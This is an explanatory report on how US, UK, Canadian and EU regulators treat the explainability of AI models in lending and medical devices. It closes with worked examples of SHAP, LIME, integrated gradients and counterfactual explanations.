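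The agencies do not define interpretability measures or ask banks that choose them for evidence that they are faithful. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a fact sheet from the research organization FinRegLab, recommends that lenders check whether an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they use it. The agencies' guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. SHAP arguably fits that definition, in which case a bank that relies on it should validate it like any other model.

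Other parts of the guidance support closer scrutiny of a deep network. Complexity raises a model's inherent risk, and a large loan portfolio raises its materiality, which calls for more rigorous oversight. A bank that buys the network from a vendor still has to understand its design and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. A large bank has another reason to understand its credit model, because it must give refused applicants accurate reasons regardless of what its examiners think of the validation.

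The boundary between included and excluded models may be awkward. If a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes an income estimate to a boosted credit model, the guidance covers the credit model but not the language model, even though an error in the estimate would distort the credit score. The agencies leave banks to determine the controls for excluded systems through their own risk management practices, so there is the least written advice for the models people understand least. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks remain responsible for the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance, which is correct as a matter of law.

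### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order that renames AI "super intelligence", a term covering the technologies that federal law calls AI and their future potential. The attached framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI. A footnote refers examiners to the April principles for other AI models, so a neural network that only predicts defaults still falls mostly under SR 26-2.

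The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among nine factors that could affect a use's risk rating. Others include the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers and the system's autonomy. Poor explainability can lead to closer human review or more testing, but the framework does not require a particular level of explainability before a bank can use a system.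 According to the framework's compliance component, opacity can also make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considers the OCC's AI guidance too weak, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, said the framework does not address the risk that a model rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason, and questioned how a bank that can't explain a denial could call its processes credible. Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

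These objections vary in strength. The framework leaves untouched a lender's existing duty under Regulation B to give a refused consumer specific reasons, though it could have instructed examiners to test whether those reasons are accurate. The objection about inconsistency has some basis. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category or require a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a bank is willing to take), yet by Morrison Foerster's account the governance component suggests that the board may establish one for AI. The two statements are compatible, since allowing a separate risk appetite is not the same as requiring one, but an examiner could easily see a conflict. The framework says only that boards "may" set limits and assign responsibilities. The April guidance reduced the board's role further. The 2011 text made the board ultimately responsible for model risk, and the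 new governance section does not mention the board.

The OCC defends its approach as technology-neutral, on the grounds that it regulates activities rather than technologies. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency expects banks to act safely and lawfully whatever tools they use, and plans regular updates because AI is changing so fast. It stresses that the framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks. Banks may still treat it as setting expectations. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that they typically comply closely with such guidance, although it is not legally binding.

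LeFlore wants all three banking agencies to act. In April the agencies said they would issue a joint request for information, or public consultation, on model risk management and banks' use of AI in "the near future". This was still only a plan in May, when Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) discussed an OCC report that named "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI. There is no sign that the agencies had issued the request by early December. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee ran a separate consultation. Better Markets (2026) and NCLC replied to it in August, and NCLC's reply partly addressed explainability standards in underwriting. Those replies may influence legislation, but they do not oblige the agencies to act.

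### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. The statement applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Under the first principle, a bank sorts its models into tiers by importance and complexity. When it assesses the complexity of newer techniques, it may consider how interpretable and explainable a model is. A network that nobody can explain can therefore end up in a higher tier, where the bank has to validate it more thoroughly. A named senior manager is responsible for the whole system, a kind of accountability that Basil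 found lacking in the OCC's framework.

The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, while both American texts define models as having quantitative outputs. So a language model that writes a credit assessment in words can fall under the British principles.

Canada has gone furthest in covering AI explicitly. Its financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks and, unlike the American guidance, has no size threshold. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative systems. An institution rates the risk of each model and uses that rating to decide how deep its controls should go, from the rationale for building the model to its retirement.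 Like the PRA, the Canadian supervisor sets no fixed level of explainability. But a Canadian bank that uses a language model to assess loan files will have to apply every step of the guideline to it, while an American bank can decide which steps make sense.

### Models that set capital

Supervisors are strictest about models that determine a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when loans go bad. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for banks, a bank can get permission to use its own model to estimate its borrowers' probability of default. A lower estimate generally means a lower capital requirement, so the bank benefits if the model understates the risk. The rules therefore require the bank to satisfy its supervisor that the model predicts well. In the United States, the capital rules for the largest banks also contained explicit validation requirements,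 according to the 2011 guidance, which contained none itself.

The EU's version, the Capital Requirements Regulation, sets several requirements that are hard to meet with a black-box model. The bank must document the model's theory, assumptions and mathematical basis, and the circumstances in which it does not work well. Its estimates must be "plausible and intuitive" and must rest on the material drivers of risk. Its directors need a general understanding of the rating system, and its senior managers need a good one. Human judgement must complement the statistical model, which is difficult if the people exercising it cannot tell what information the model already uses.

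In its August 2023 follow-up report on machine learning, the European Banking Authority did not rule out any technique, including deep networks. It recommended that banks avoid complexity unless a significant improvement in prediction justifies it, and that they analyse how each input affects the output and whether the relationship makes economic sense. It also wanted everyone involved, from developers to the board, to understand the model well enough for their role. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues have since proposed that supervisors accept less explainability from models that perform better, but the current EU capital rules require both good predictions and estimates that make sense.

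These demands also affect lending. A European bank must give the ratings it uses to calculate its capital requirements an essential role in approving credit, so it cannot show the supervisor an intelligible model and choose borrowers with an unrelated neural network. This may help explain why the banks in the ECB's workshops mostly used tree-based models to score credit.

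## What must the maker of a medical AI explain, and to whom?

The maker of a medical AI must show that the product works for its stated purpose and tell the professionals who use it how well it works. The maker has no duty comparable to that of a European bank, which must show its supervisor that the estimates from a capital model make economic sense. Doctors have often prescribed drugs that worked in trials before anyone knew how they worked, and regulators treat deep networks similarly. American law departs from this approach for some software that advises doctors, because how well the software explains its advice can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all.

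### What the FDA wants to know about a device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA compares the two products' purpose, technology, safety and performance.

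A doctor can learn a good deal about a black box from its performance figures. Suppose the maker of the chest X-ray network from the first section tests it on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. The network flags 180 of the 200, a sensitivity of 90%, and clears 720 of the other 800, a specificity of 90%. Of the 260 people it flags, 69% have pneumonia. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, the same network would flag about 9 of them along with 99 people who don't have it, so only 8% of those flagged would have pneumonia. A radiologist who knows the network's sensitivity and specificity and the local rate of pneumonia can work this out without knowing how the network works internally.

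In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published guiding principles titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define transparency as how clearly the maker communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They treat explainability as how well a person can understand an account of that logic. A deep network's logic is often not available in any form a doctor could use, and the principles allow for that.

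The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers a product's whole life. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency recommends that makers submit a description of the device, evidence of its performance and a plan for managing its risks. It also encourages clear labelling that explains what the AI does, what its limitations are and how to use it. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Its recommendations will not be binding even when it is final.

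Neither document requires a maker to explain individual outputs. The FDA could clear an X-ray network that displays only a probability, provided the test results and labelling were good enough.

### What the public summaries disclose

Performance data can substitute for an explanation only if doctors and hospitals can see them. The FDA publishes a summary for each device it authorises, but researchers have found large gaps in these summaries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, more than three quarters of them in radiology. Only 53.3% of the summaries included details of a study, and 46.7% gave a sample size, with a median of 300. Six of the studies were randomised trials. The demographics of the people tested appeared in 4.5% of the summaries, and an assessment of bias in 8.7%.

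Public summaries for newer devices are only somewhat more complete. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examines the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested. A radiologist with only the public summary could not do the calculation above for most of these devices.

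The FDA sees more than it publishes, so a figure missing from a summary doesn't mean the maker never measured it. The gaps mainly affect people outside the agency. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that the documents can contain much technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders few ways to assess a device. They present this as a hypothesis still to be tested, but the figures from both studies are consistent with it.

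### When an explanation takes software out of regulation

Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
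2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

Under Criterion 4, software is legally a medical device if its maker doesn't give doctors enough information to check its advice. If the maker does provide that information, it may not need the FDA's permission to sell the software.

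The FDA describes how to meet this criterion in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The consultancy Innolitics transcribes the current text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The agency recommends that the maker state the product's purpose, users and patients, list the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated. The software should also show the professional the relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. These recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether the algorithm is a trade secret.

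One of the FDA's examples comes close to describing a deep network that works from health records. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for a doctor. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and discloses its purpose and overall performance. The software still fails Criterion 4 because the doctor can't tell which information from the record it uses or which key variables influenced its recommendations. It also fails because the maker gives too little detail about the development and validation data for the doctor to judge whether the results apply to other patients.

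That last objection is about as close as the FDA comes to demanding explanations of individual outputs. The maker could answer it with a SHAP list of the inputs that counted most for each patient. But the guidance doesn't call for evidence that such a list is faithful to the model. And a maker that believes its software qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to submit it for review, so the FDA may never check the explanation on which the exemption depends.

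The argument for the exemption is that doctors will check the AI's recommendations. This depends on doctors noticing when a recommendation rests on poor grounds, and researchers have run experiments to test whether clinicians do.

### How the FDA's reading changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on the exemption in 2022 and read it narrowly. To meet Criterion 3, software had to offer a list of options, because the statute refers to "recommendations" in the plural. The software also could not support time-critical decisions. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions not in the statute.

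The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the revision does not fundamentally loosen regulation. The FDA still considers software that gives a single recommendation to be a device, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It has not defined "clinically appropriate".

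Software for time-critical decisions still can't qualify for the exemption, but the FDA now bases this on Criterion 4. It argues that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. So a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may escape regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours does not. The FDA's point is sensible for explanations in general, since even a faithful one is useless to a doctor who can't read it in time.

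The FDA also relaxed what it expects a maker to describe. In 2022 it recommended that the maker summarize the logic or methods behind its software's recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods, at a level of detail that suits the user. The guidance gives "AI/ML techniques" as one example of a general approach. The FDA surely doesn't mean that those words alone would be enough, but it now puts less emphasis on how a model works and more on what a busy doctor can use.

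The FDA's guidance also repeatedly emphasises "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. This is harder for deep networks to satisfy, because part of their appeal is that they may find patterns nobody has published. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't address tools that rely on novel data, proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence.

### An X-ray classifier and a language model

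Suppose one company sells the deep network that reads chest X-rays. Another sells a language model that reads a patient's notes, suggests treatments for pneumonia, and links each suggestion to the relevant guideline.

| Criterion | X-ray network | Language model that cites guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fails | Passes if it uses only written records and single test results |
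| 2. Medical information | Fails, because the FDA does not count the image itself as medical information | Passes |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis | Passes with a list of options |
| 4. Basis open to review | Makes no difference | Uncertain |

The X-ray network would fail Criterion 1 even if its maker could explain it perfectly, so it is a device. The exemption therefore gives makers of medical imaging models no incentive to explain them better.

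The language model has a much better chance of being exempt. Under the FDA's guidance, software that uses clinical guidelines to offer order options for adults with pneumonia symptoms is exempt if it also meets Criterion 4. The language model could also use the X-ray network's findings, because the FDA counts a summary of the output from legally marketed detection software as medical information.

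Whether citing a guideline meets Criterion 4 depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical case for a treatment, the doctor can compare the guideline with the patient's notes and judge whether the suggestion is sound. This check would reveal an invented citation or a drug that the patient is allergic to. But if "basis" means whatever led the model to its suggestion, a citation isn't enough, because the model might have picked the drug because it was common in its training data and then found a guideline to support it.

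The guidance has language that fits both meanings. Most of its examples of acceptable software match patients to guidelines or studies, which supports the medical reading. Yet the FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and in the mammography example it wanted them to know which variables had influenced the output. The medical reading seems more likely to prevail, because doctors can act on a medical justification and no maker can yet fully show why a large language model recommended one drug over another. A maker could then comply by justifying the recommendation, even though the law appears to require an explanation of how the software reached it.

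The exemption would not cover a version that raises an alarm about sepsis. It also would not cover a version for patients, because Criterion 3 requires a professional user. For the version doctors use, Covington finds that the FDA has not directly addressed how generative AI could meet the criteria.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is explicitly neither guidance nor policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open when a generative AI function counts as a device. For functions that do count, the FDA is considering tests modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten areas the tests might cover, which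 include clinical knowledge, recognition of emergencies and the ability to express uncertainty, but not the ability to explain how the model reached an output. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, and the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI by the autumn of 2027.

There is little precedent so far for generative AI in medical devices. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one, which UpDoc got through the 510(k) procedure in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. If so, the medical decision comes from ordinary software that people can inspect.

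### Predictive tools in health records

Software that the FDA does not regulate may still fall under HTI-1, a rule for electronic health records that the Department of Health and Human Services finalised in late 2023. The rule applies to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified record systems, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for such tools.

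HTI-1 requires developers to disclose 31 "source attributes", which describe how they built and validated the tool and how they maintain it, whether or not the tool is a medical device. The California Attorney General (2026) compares the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label. A doctor can learn from the card whether the developer tested the model on similar patients, but not why the model gave a particular patient a high score. Still, the card includes much of the information the FDA found missing in the mammography example.

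The department now wants to drop the requirement. Its proposed HTI-5 rule, published on 29 December 2025, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria for health record software and revise seven. ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, confirms in its overview, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, that one revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

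Cards do little good at the bedside if doctors never open them, but hospital committees can also use them to compare tools before buying. Evidence on bedside use alone therefore would not show whether the cards are useful. Comments on HTI-5 closed on 27 February 2026, and it was still a proposal in early August. If the department adopts it unchanged, a predictive tool that qualifies for the FDA exemption could operate with no federal disclosure rule of this kind. The only information left would be what its maker provides to keep the exemption.

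### Europe's rules for devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose advice doctors can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, must assess it. The language model that cites guidelines would therefore probably be a regulated device in Europe even if it were not regulated in America. The maker must supply clinical evidence and instructions that cover the device's purpose, performance and remaining risks, but the regulation does not mention explainability.

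The AI Act adds more specific duties. A medical device that contains AI is a high-risk AI system if a notified body must assess it. Under Article 13, the maker must design the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a hospital. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could make it unsafe. "Where applicable", they must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

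"Interpret" in Article 13 refers to the model's output, not its inner workings. A radiologist who sees "pneumonia: 0.8" needs to know whether 0.8 is a probability, how often such scores are right, and for which patients the network is less reliable. Good performance data can provide all of that. The words "where applicable" also suggest that a maker has to describe any explanation features the product has, but doesn't always have to build them. A hospital could argue for a stricter reading if nobody can use a particular system appropriately without knowing why it flagged a patient. No court has had to decide, because these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

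Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what may help them interpret the output. A heat map could therefore contribute to compliance, though a misleading one would make oversight worse.

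Device makers had hoped that the Digital Omnibus would free them from these duties. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI was exempted and medical devices were not. Makers did get an extra year, until 2 August 2028, but in March MedTech Europe (2026) had called even that date unrealistic. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, explains in *Artificial intelligence* that a single assessment will cover both laws, with the AI Act's requirements applying directly.

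In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed amending the device regulation and the AI Act so that the Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent (summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*). If the EU adopted the proposal in that form, the Act's Articles 13 and 14 would no longer bind device makers directly, and any similar duties would have to come through device law.

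Patients get little from either article, because both concern the people who use the system. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage of patients. Most diagnostic devices count as high-risk under a different provision, so Article 86 does not cover them. The GDPR's right to an explanation seldom helps either, since a doctor normally makes the final decision. A European who is refused a loan can therefore demand a fuller account of the model's role than a patient whose X-ray a network wrongly cleared. The patient has to ask the doctor, who may know only the network's error rate.

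## How do the standard explanation methods work?

Lenders and medical software makers that need to explain a deep network's outputs have to use post hoc methods. The standard ones are Shapley values (usually as SHAP), LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual search. All of them compare the model's output for the actual input with its output for other inputs, so the explanation depends on which other inputs someone picks.

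### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. When people use his method to explain a model, the players are the inputs and the gain is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

Suppose a lender's model gives risk points for high card use and for a missed payment:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
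|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 0 | 30 |
| High card use | 10 | 80 |

An applicant with both factors has 80 points. Card use alone accounts for 10 and a missed payment alone for 30, so the other 40 come from the combination. Shapley's method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points each factor adds. If card use comes first, it adds 10 points and the missed payment then adds 70. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 30 and card use then adds 50. The Shapley shares are therefore 30 points for card use (the average of 10 and 50) and 50 for the missed payment (the average of 70 and 30).

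With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present, so the second bracket is the change from adding i to them. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of the n! possible input orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In the card example, S is either empty or contains the other factor, and each case has a weight of one half.

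Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They prove that it is the only way to give each input a single number while meeting three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the output and the reference. An absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its share must not fall. The proof assumes v(S) is already defined, so someone still has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. Most models can't run with a missing input, so SHAP software usually fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the outputs.

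The shares describe the score, not the decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with 40 points or more. Without the high card use, the applicant would have had 30 points, and without the missed payment, 10, so removing either factor would have led to approval. The shares of 30 and 50 don't show this and can suggest the opposite, because subtracting the card share from 80 leaves 50, which would seem to mean a refusal. An applicant who learned that the missed payment counted most might wait years for it to drop off the record, when paying down a card would have been enough.

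### The comparison group changes the reasons

Even a simple model with no interactions between inputs can yield different reasons for the same refusal, depending on the comparison values used. Suppose risk equals 2a + b, and a refused applicant has a = 5 and b = 8, for a risk of 18. In a model like this, an input's Shapley share is its weight times the difference between its value and the comparison value.

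| Comparison | a | b | Risk | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 × (5 − 3) = 4 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Applicants who barely passed | 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

The gap is 10 points either way, but b ranks first against the average applicant and a ranks first against those who barely passed. Both calculations are correct, and they correspond to the two comparisons that the US lending commentary accepts. If a model has twenty inputs and the notice lists four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors the applicant hears about.

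SHAP normally starts from the model's average output, which resembles a comparison with all applicants. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, prefer a comparison with someone the model would approve. Their version, called Baseline Shapley, fills in absent inputs from a single approved applicant. They leave open whether that should be someone with near-perfect values, someone with median values, or the approvable case closest to the refused applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine the bank's procedure and find that the rules and purpose of refusal notices justify some of its choices but leave others unresolved, which the mathematics doesn't settle either.

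The choice of comparison group can matter more than errors in the model. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained boosted trees on simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these groups changed the leading reason for refusal for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%.

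In one of their more extreme cases, an applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53% of their card limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payment was by far the leading reason, and card debt counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card debt became the leading reason. Both groups had barely passed, so the commentary seems to allow either. A lender should probably choose its comparison group before it sees the reasons, because otherwise it could pick whichever group gives the most convenient reasons.

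### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME takes one case and fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour nearby. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it mainly for text and images. To explain how a model classified a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with some of the words deleted and runs the model on each. It then looks for a weighted sum g, using only a few words, that makes the following as small as possible:

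Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's output. The factor π(z) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original, so the most similar copies count most in the fit. The user gets a short list of words with positive or negative weights. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Such a list can expose a bad model quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which isn't a deep network, to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94% accurate on test data. For one message, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A validator who saw this would have good reason to doubt that the accuracy would hold outside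 this dataset.

LIME assumes that a weighted sum describes the model well near the case. Suppose an applicant to the lender with the two-unit model has £50,000 of income and £40,000 of debt. Both units are at zero, so the score is 0 and the lender refuses. If LIME tries only variations within £3,000 of the applicant's figures, they all score 0 too, and both income and debt get a weight of zero. Wider variations would give other weights, and the model doesn't determine how wide they should be. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refusal notices because a local fit is little use when the nearest approved applicant is far away. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful weighted sum may not exist, and suggest reporting how well the weighted sum fits the variations, which is a figure validators should ask for.

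### Integrated gradients: adding up the slope

A gradient measures how fast a network's output changes as each input changes slightly. Software can compute it for every input at once, with the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights. But the gradient alone has the same weakness as a narrow LIME neighbourhood. For the applicant with £50,000 of income and £40,000 of debt, the gradient is zero because small changes in either amount don't change the output.

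Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by starting from a baseline input and moving in a straight line to the actual one, adding up the gradients along the way. The contribution of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline and F is the network. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the actual input. The integral is the average gradient for input i along the line, and the term in front is the distance that input has moved.

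The baseline is an approved applicant with £60,000 of income and £30,000 of debt, who scores 4. The first unit stays above zero for the first two thirds of the line from this baseline to the refused applicant. Over that part, the gradient per £10,000 is 2 for income and −4 for debt. Both gradients are zero for the rest of the line. Income falls by £10,000, so it contributes −1 × 2 × ⅔, or about −1.33. Debt rises by £10,000, so it contributes 1 × −4 × ⅔, or about −2.67. The two contributions add up to the whole drop in score from 4 to 0.

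For the same two applicants, Shapley values give −1 for income and −3 for debt. The methods produce the same ranking here, but their results can differ greatly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

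Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. None of these sets determines which baseline to use. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture. This can cause trouble on an X-ray because a pixel that is already black matches the baseline, so its contribution is exactly zero, even if darkness is the sign of disease, as it can be with a collapsed lung.

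### Counterfactual search

The other methods divide up an output, whereas a counterfactual search looks for a change that would have produced a different one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, hold the model fixed and look for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wanted, and d is the distance between the actual and altered inputs. The search raises λ, the weight on reaching y′, until the model's output is close enough to y′. The resulting explanation is a sentence such as "you would have been approved with lower card use". In the card example, the search could also find "you would have been approved without the missed payment", but the applicant can lower their card use and can't undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several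 counterfactuals in many situations.

The result of the search depends on how it measures distance. The refused applicant from the first section could have got the loan with £20,000 less debt or £40,000 more income, and the debt change is smaller in pounds. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that input typically varies in the data. If incomes typically differ from the median by £20,000 and debts by £5,000, the income change counts as 2 and the debt change as 4, so the search selects the income change instead.

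Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −1. When they restricted race to valid values, it produced a grade average of 8.4 for one student whose actual average was 2.7. A better distance measure removed these unrealistic grades. In the remaining counterfactuals, Black students would reach an average predicted score if their exam score were different and they were white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

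The search also assumes that each input can change by itself. But an applicant who raises their income by changing jobs may lose points for having started the new job recently. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification, partly because counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their data, and a mistake usually affects one figure at a time.

### What changes with a deep network

A deep network has gradients, which make integrated gradients possible and counterfactual search faster. Tree ensembles don't have useful gradients because their output changes in jumps. But a bank that buys a network from a vendor may receive only its scores, in which case the bank can't use integrated gradients and has to search for counterfactuals by trial and error.

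Correlated inputs cause problems for SHAP when a model has interactions. When SHAP fills in absent inputs independently, it creates records of people who can't exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data of a person who has never married but is a husband. A scorecard would add up the points for such a record as usual, but a deep network's output could be almost anything, because training never constrained it on records like these. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls filling in inputs this way inherently misleading.

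The alternative is to fill in absent inputs with values that fit the known ones. This avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that two highly correlated inputs may then get similar credit even if the model uses only one of them. A US lender that relied on such a result could name a factor its model never considered, which the commentary forbids. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two approaches give the same results only when the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of a loan file. For refusal notices, filling in values independently seems easier to defend, since it never credits an input that the model ignores.

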